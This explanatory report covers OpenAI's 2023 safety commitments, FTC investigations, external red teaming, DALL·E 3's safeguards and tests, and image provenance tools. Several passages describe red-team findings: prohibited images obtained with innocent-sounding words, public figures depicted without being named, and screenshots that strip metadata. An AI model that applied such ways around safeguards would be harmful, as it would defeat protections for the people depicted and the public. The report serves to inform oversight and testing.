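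OpenAI proposed a further agreement on November 30, 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require evidence of adequate safeguards before anyone passed each limit. This would address a weakness of the 2023 red-teaming commitment, which lets a company release a model whatever the tests find. It is only a proposal so far, and the labs would first have to agree on how to measure ability.

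### The FTC's questions

The FTC's civil investigative demand, which leaked on July 13, 2023, concerned products that people were already using, whereas the White House commitments mostly concerned models that did not exist yet. According to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023), the 20-page demand contained 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents.

Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) describes two lines of inquiry. One was privacy and data security. The FTC wanted to know where OpenAI got its training data, how it kept personal information out of that data, and how it had handled a March 2023 incident that temporarily exposed users' sensitive information. The other was harm to consumers, including to their reputations. The FTC asked how OpenAI tested for false or disparaging statements about real people, what it did about complaints, and whether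 it treated public figures differently.

The agency also asked how OpenAI assessed the safety of its products before launching them. Eight days after the leak, OpenAI promised at the White House to publish similar information about its future models, but it kept some discretion over what to leave out.

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. For example, a company that advertised conversations as private while knowing that a flaw exposed them would be deceiving its customers. If it made no such claim but left the flaw in place, the FTC could still argue that this was unfair, because customers cannot inspect the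 company's servers.

False statements about people are harder to fit into this law. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour and it invents a fraud conviction. The neighbour is harmed but may never have used the product, and the company did not choose the words. Mintz cites a 2002 case over claims that the drug company Eli Lilly had disclosed the email addresses of more than 600 people taking Prozac. That case was about true information that a company had failed to protect, so it offers only limited support for a case about statements a model made up.

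The FTC can issue such a demand if it has reason to believe that a company may hold information relevant to a possible violation, so the demand did not mean the agency had found that OpenAI broke the law. It can file a complaint only if it has reason to believe that someone has broken the law. Altman wrote on Twitter that he was disappointed that the investigation began with a leak, but that OpenAI would work with the agency and was "confident we follow the law".

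The letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published that September objected to the FTC's questions about users who had found ways around ChatGPT's filters, accusing the agency of directing OpenAI to "snitch" on them. OpenAI had already promised the White House that it would work toward sharing information with governments about attempts to circumvent safeguards, but that promise let it decide what to share and whether to identify anyone.

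### No public outcome, and a new investigation

No outcome of the 2023 investigation is public. In October 2024, fifteen months after the leak revealed the investigation, EPIC filed a complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), asking the FTC to open an investigation into the company under Section 5. In March 2025 Merrick Wayne requested the agency's records on OpenAI under the Freedom of Information Act. The correspondence in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (Wayne, 2025) shows that the FTC acknowledged the request but contains no findings. The agency doesn't have to announce when it closes an investigation, so it may have dropped this one quietly.

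On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had signed Trump's accord the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026), but the investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so the accord cannot have prompted it. The FTC declined to give details, and it is unclear whether it is using anything it learned from OpenAI in 2023.

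On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials could matter a great deal because the FTC can most easily prove deception by comparing what a company told customers with what it knew. A company's public statements about safety might become evidence in the same way.

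Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name the companies. A group of state attorneys general had already sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands for documents. They sued under consumer-protection laws, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

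## Outside testing: the Red Teaming Network and DALL·E 3

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that independent experts would help test its major new models. On September 19 it invited experts to apply to a new Red Teaming Network. The next day it announced DALL·E 3, an image generator that other outside experts had already tested.

### A standing pool of testers

OpenAI had previously recruited outside testers for one model at a time, usually before a major release. It now wanted a pool of people it could call on at any stage of a model's development. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, finance, law and linguistics. Applicants did not need experience with AI. A child-protection worker, for example, may recognise a manipulative message that a programmer would miss.

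Members might give as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. In ten hours a chemist can try many dangerous requests, but probably can't also check whether OpenAI fixed the problems. OpenAI chose members for each project and paid them for their work. Members had to sign confidentiality agreements, and some of their work could stay secret indefinitely, although OpenAI pointed out that it had published many earlier red-teaming findings.

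Applications closed on December 1, 2023, and OpenAI was still using the network almost two years later. In 2024 OpenAI had members rate side-by-side conversations with two of its models, GPT-4o and o1, without knowing which was which. According to OpenAI (2025), members also tested GPT-4o's image generator. They later tested the video generator Sora 2, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) credits their work with changes to its filters and blocklists.

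By July 2026 OpenAI also had an AI system, GPT-Red, for this kind of testing. It attacks a model repeatedly and builds on the attempts that succeed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). It can try far more attacks than a human team.

### Red teaming and audits

OpenAI called the network a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". In a financial audit, the company does not write the accounting rules, and the auditor gives its own opinion on the accounts. By contrast, OpenAI decided what the network's members would test, how to respond to their findings and how much to publish. Their work could still make a model safer, since OpenAI had good reason to find faults before its customers did. But the public could not treat their participation as approval, and OpenAI warned against doing so in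 its acknowledgements to the DALL·E 3 testers.

OpenAI later set up third-party assessments, in which outside organisations check its claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes these assessments, which are closer to an audit, from red teaming. OpenAI said payment never depended on the results, but it reviewed and approved what assessors published.

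In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for this work give AI labs time to fix problems before assessors publish and allow labs to request redactions. Two months later OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work.

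Some researchers thought these limits were too tight. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

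### How DALL·E 3 handled a request

OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on captioned images after training another model to write better captions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* credits these captions with making the image generator follow users' prompts more closely.

When a ChatGPT user asked for an image, GPT-4 wrote a fuller description and passed it to DALL·E 3. Given "A portrait of a veterinarian", for example, GPT-4 described several different scenes, filling in details the user had left open.

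OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes safeguards at six points:

1. OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent images, and some hate symbols, from the training data.
2. ChatGPT refused to write image descriptions for some sensitive requests.
3. Classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, checked the conversation for requests that broke OpenAI's rules.
4. Blocklists caught particular words and names.
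5. GPT-4's rewriting took out the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms.
6. Other classifiers examined the finished image and could block it before the user saw it.

Women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that OpenAI filtered out of the training data, so strict filtering left the model with fewer pictures of women to learn from. OpenAI therefore relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. This reduced the bias, but it probably also left more borderline images in the data for later safeguards to handle.

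The check on the finished image mattered because testers of early versions had obtained prohibited images with innocent-sounding words, which a text filter can easily miss. OpenAI built a classifier to detect sexual images, but at first it often failed when only a small part of the picture was offensive, and it caught one of 64 difficult images in a test set.

OpenAI improved the classifier partly by pasting pieces of sexual images into harmless ones and training it on the results. To keep the classifier from simply learning to detect pasting, OpenAI also pasted harmless pieces into harmless images. After these and several other changes, the classifier caught 50 of the 64. On another test set, it still wrongly flagged about a tenth of the harmless images, down from 22%.

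### The tests on public figures

OpenAI first gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small group of users. About 3,500 of their images showed public figures, sometimes when the user had not named anyone. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a filter that checked finished images for public figures. It then ran two tests.

In the first test, GPT-4 wrote 500 requests for images of public figures. One was for Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, and the system changed his name to "a political leader". OpenAI used a classifier to find faces in the images and GPT-4 to identify them, and people reviewed the answers. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

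The second test used 500 real requests from the trial, which OpenAI picked because they were likely to produce public figures.

| What happened | Share of the 500 requests |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| The system made an image without a public figure | 36.5% |
| The system made an image of a public figure | About 0.7% |

The 0.7% rate looks very low partly because the system refused nearly two-thirds of the requests. About one in 50 of the images it did make showed a public figure. Users can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

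The results may also make the new safeguards look somewhat more effective than they were, because OpenAI used the same trial to design them and to supply the prompts for the second test. New testers with other ideas might have been better at getting around the safeguards.

The outside testers found other weaknesses, including ways to get images of public figures without naming them and realistic pictures of made-up events, including political ones. They were less worried about forged documents because they thought other software was better for making them. Testers who asked for diagrams related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons found little risk, partly because the images were scientifically wrong.

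The protection against weapons diagrams came partly from the model's lack of skill, so it could weaken as models improved. Realism has already become a larger problem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the system card for an image model released in September 2026, warns that without safeguards the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes.

### Bias and the rewritten prompts

When a request did not describe the people in it, DALL·E 3 tended to show them as white, young and female. OpenAI changed GPT-4's instructions so it would add more varied descriptions. This raised the system's score from 60.8 to 64.0 on an internal test of how well it rewrote such prompts. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

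When a second model rewrote the prompt again, the score rose further, to as much as 77.1. But OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because it was simpler and faster. That was defensible for a consumer product, though it left in some bias that OpenAI knew how to remove.

The rewriting could also change things the user had not asked to change. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park, the blurred park behind him changed too. In another case, the rewriting added a Filipino man and a freckled white woman to a kingdom of potato people.

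Other stereotypes remained. DALL·E 3 often showed blind and deaf people with their eyes or ears covered and tended to give people conventionally attractive bodies. OpenAI acknowledged that its more varied defaults might not match the population of any particular place, and said it would look at letting users customise them.

### Did the White House commitments cover DALL·E 3?

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), gives DALL·E 2 as an example of the image-generation frontier that a new model had to exceed to be covered. OpenAI presented DALL·E 3 as a notable improvement on DALL·E 2, so it was probably covered.

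OpenAI could have argued that the commitments did not cover DALL·E 3. They apply only to new models more powerful than any already released, and other companies also sold image generators. Nobody had the job of deciding whether DALL·E 3 was more powerful than all of them. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, thought the commitments would not apply to systems that lacked GPT-4's breadth, which would exclude a model that only makes images. But it is hard to see why the text would mention DALL·E 2 if image generators were not covered.

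The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) is less clear on this point. Its scope clause compares a new model with the same company's best model and no longer mentions image generation. If OpenAI had signed it, the company would have had to decide whether to compare DALL·E 3 with DALL·E 2 or with GPT-4.

OpenAI did most of what the red-teaming commitment describes. It used its own staff and outside experts, 16 of whom it thanked by name, to examine weapons, disinformation, sexual content and bias. It did not focus on tool use or self-replication because it thought an image generator made no meaningful difference to those risks. This seems reasonable, and the commitment only asks companies to consider such risks when they design their testing.

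OpenAI also largely kept its promise of a public report. It published the system card 16 days before paying ChatGPT customers got DALL·E 3, and the card covered the model's limitations, its biases and the results of adversarial tests. However, the card mostly gave the outside testers' findings as examples, so readers can't tell how often an attack worked.

It is doubtful that the commitments caused any of this, since OpenAI had done much the same for DALL·E 2.

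### Telling where an image came from

OpenAI was slower to act on provenance, meaning evidence of where an image came from. The companies had promised watermarks or provenance data for images from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". The commitment included no deadline for developing that system, so a company could release an image generator without marks and still comply if its marking system was unfinished. When DALL·E 3 reached ChatGPT in October 2023, its images carried no provenance metadata.

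OpenAI had also promised a detection tool, and it had an early version for internal use only. This classifier estimated whether an image came from DALL·E 3. In OpenAI's early tests, it was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression, or after text or part of a real photo was pasted over a small area. OpenAI cautioned that the classifier could show only that an image was likely to have come from DALL·E.

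In *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*, a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, OpenAI explained why it had started with a classifier. Taking a screenshot removes metadata, the information stored in the image file. OpenAI also thought people could evade existing watermarks fairly easily. A classifier analyzes the picture itself, so it can still work after such changes, but the public can't use it unless OpenAI gives them access.

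OpenAI was also wary of giving people false confidence. In July 2023, the month of the White House commitments, it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because of the tool's low accuracy. It worried that people had relied on the tool for important decisions despite OpenAI's warnings.

In February 2024 OpenAI began adding metadata to new DALL·E 3 images, using an industry standard called C2PA. VentureBeat noted that images made before the change would not have the metadata. In May OpenAI invited a first group of outside researchers to apply to test the classifier. According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' AI models.

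When most images are real, even a low error rate can mean that many of the images the classifier flags are real. If a newspaper checked 10,000 pictures, 100 from DALL·E 3 and the rest photographs, the classifier would catch about 98 of the 100. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would also flag about 50 photographs, so roughly a third of the pictures it flagged would be real.

OpenAI released a public verification tool in May 2026, nearly three years after the White House promise. That month the company also began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to its images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the watermark can survive a screenshot, while the metadata carries more information. The tool checks for both, so it can't identify DALL·E 3's earliest ChatGPT images, which have neither.
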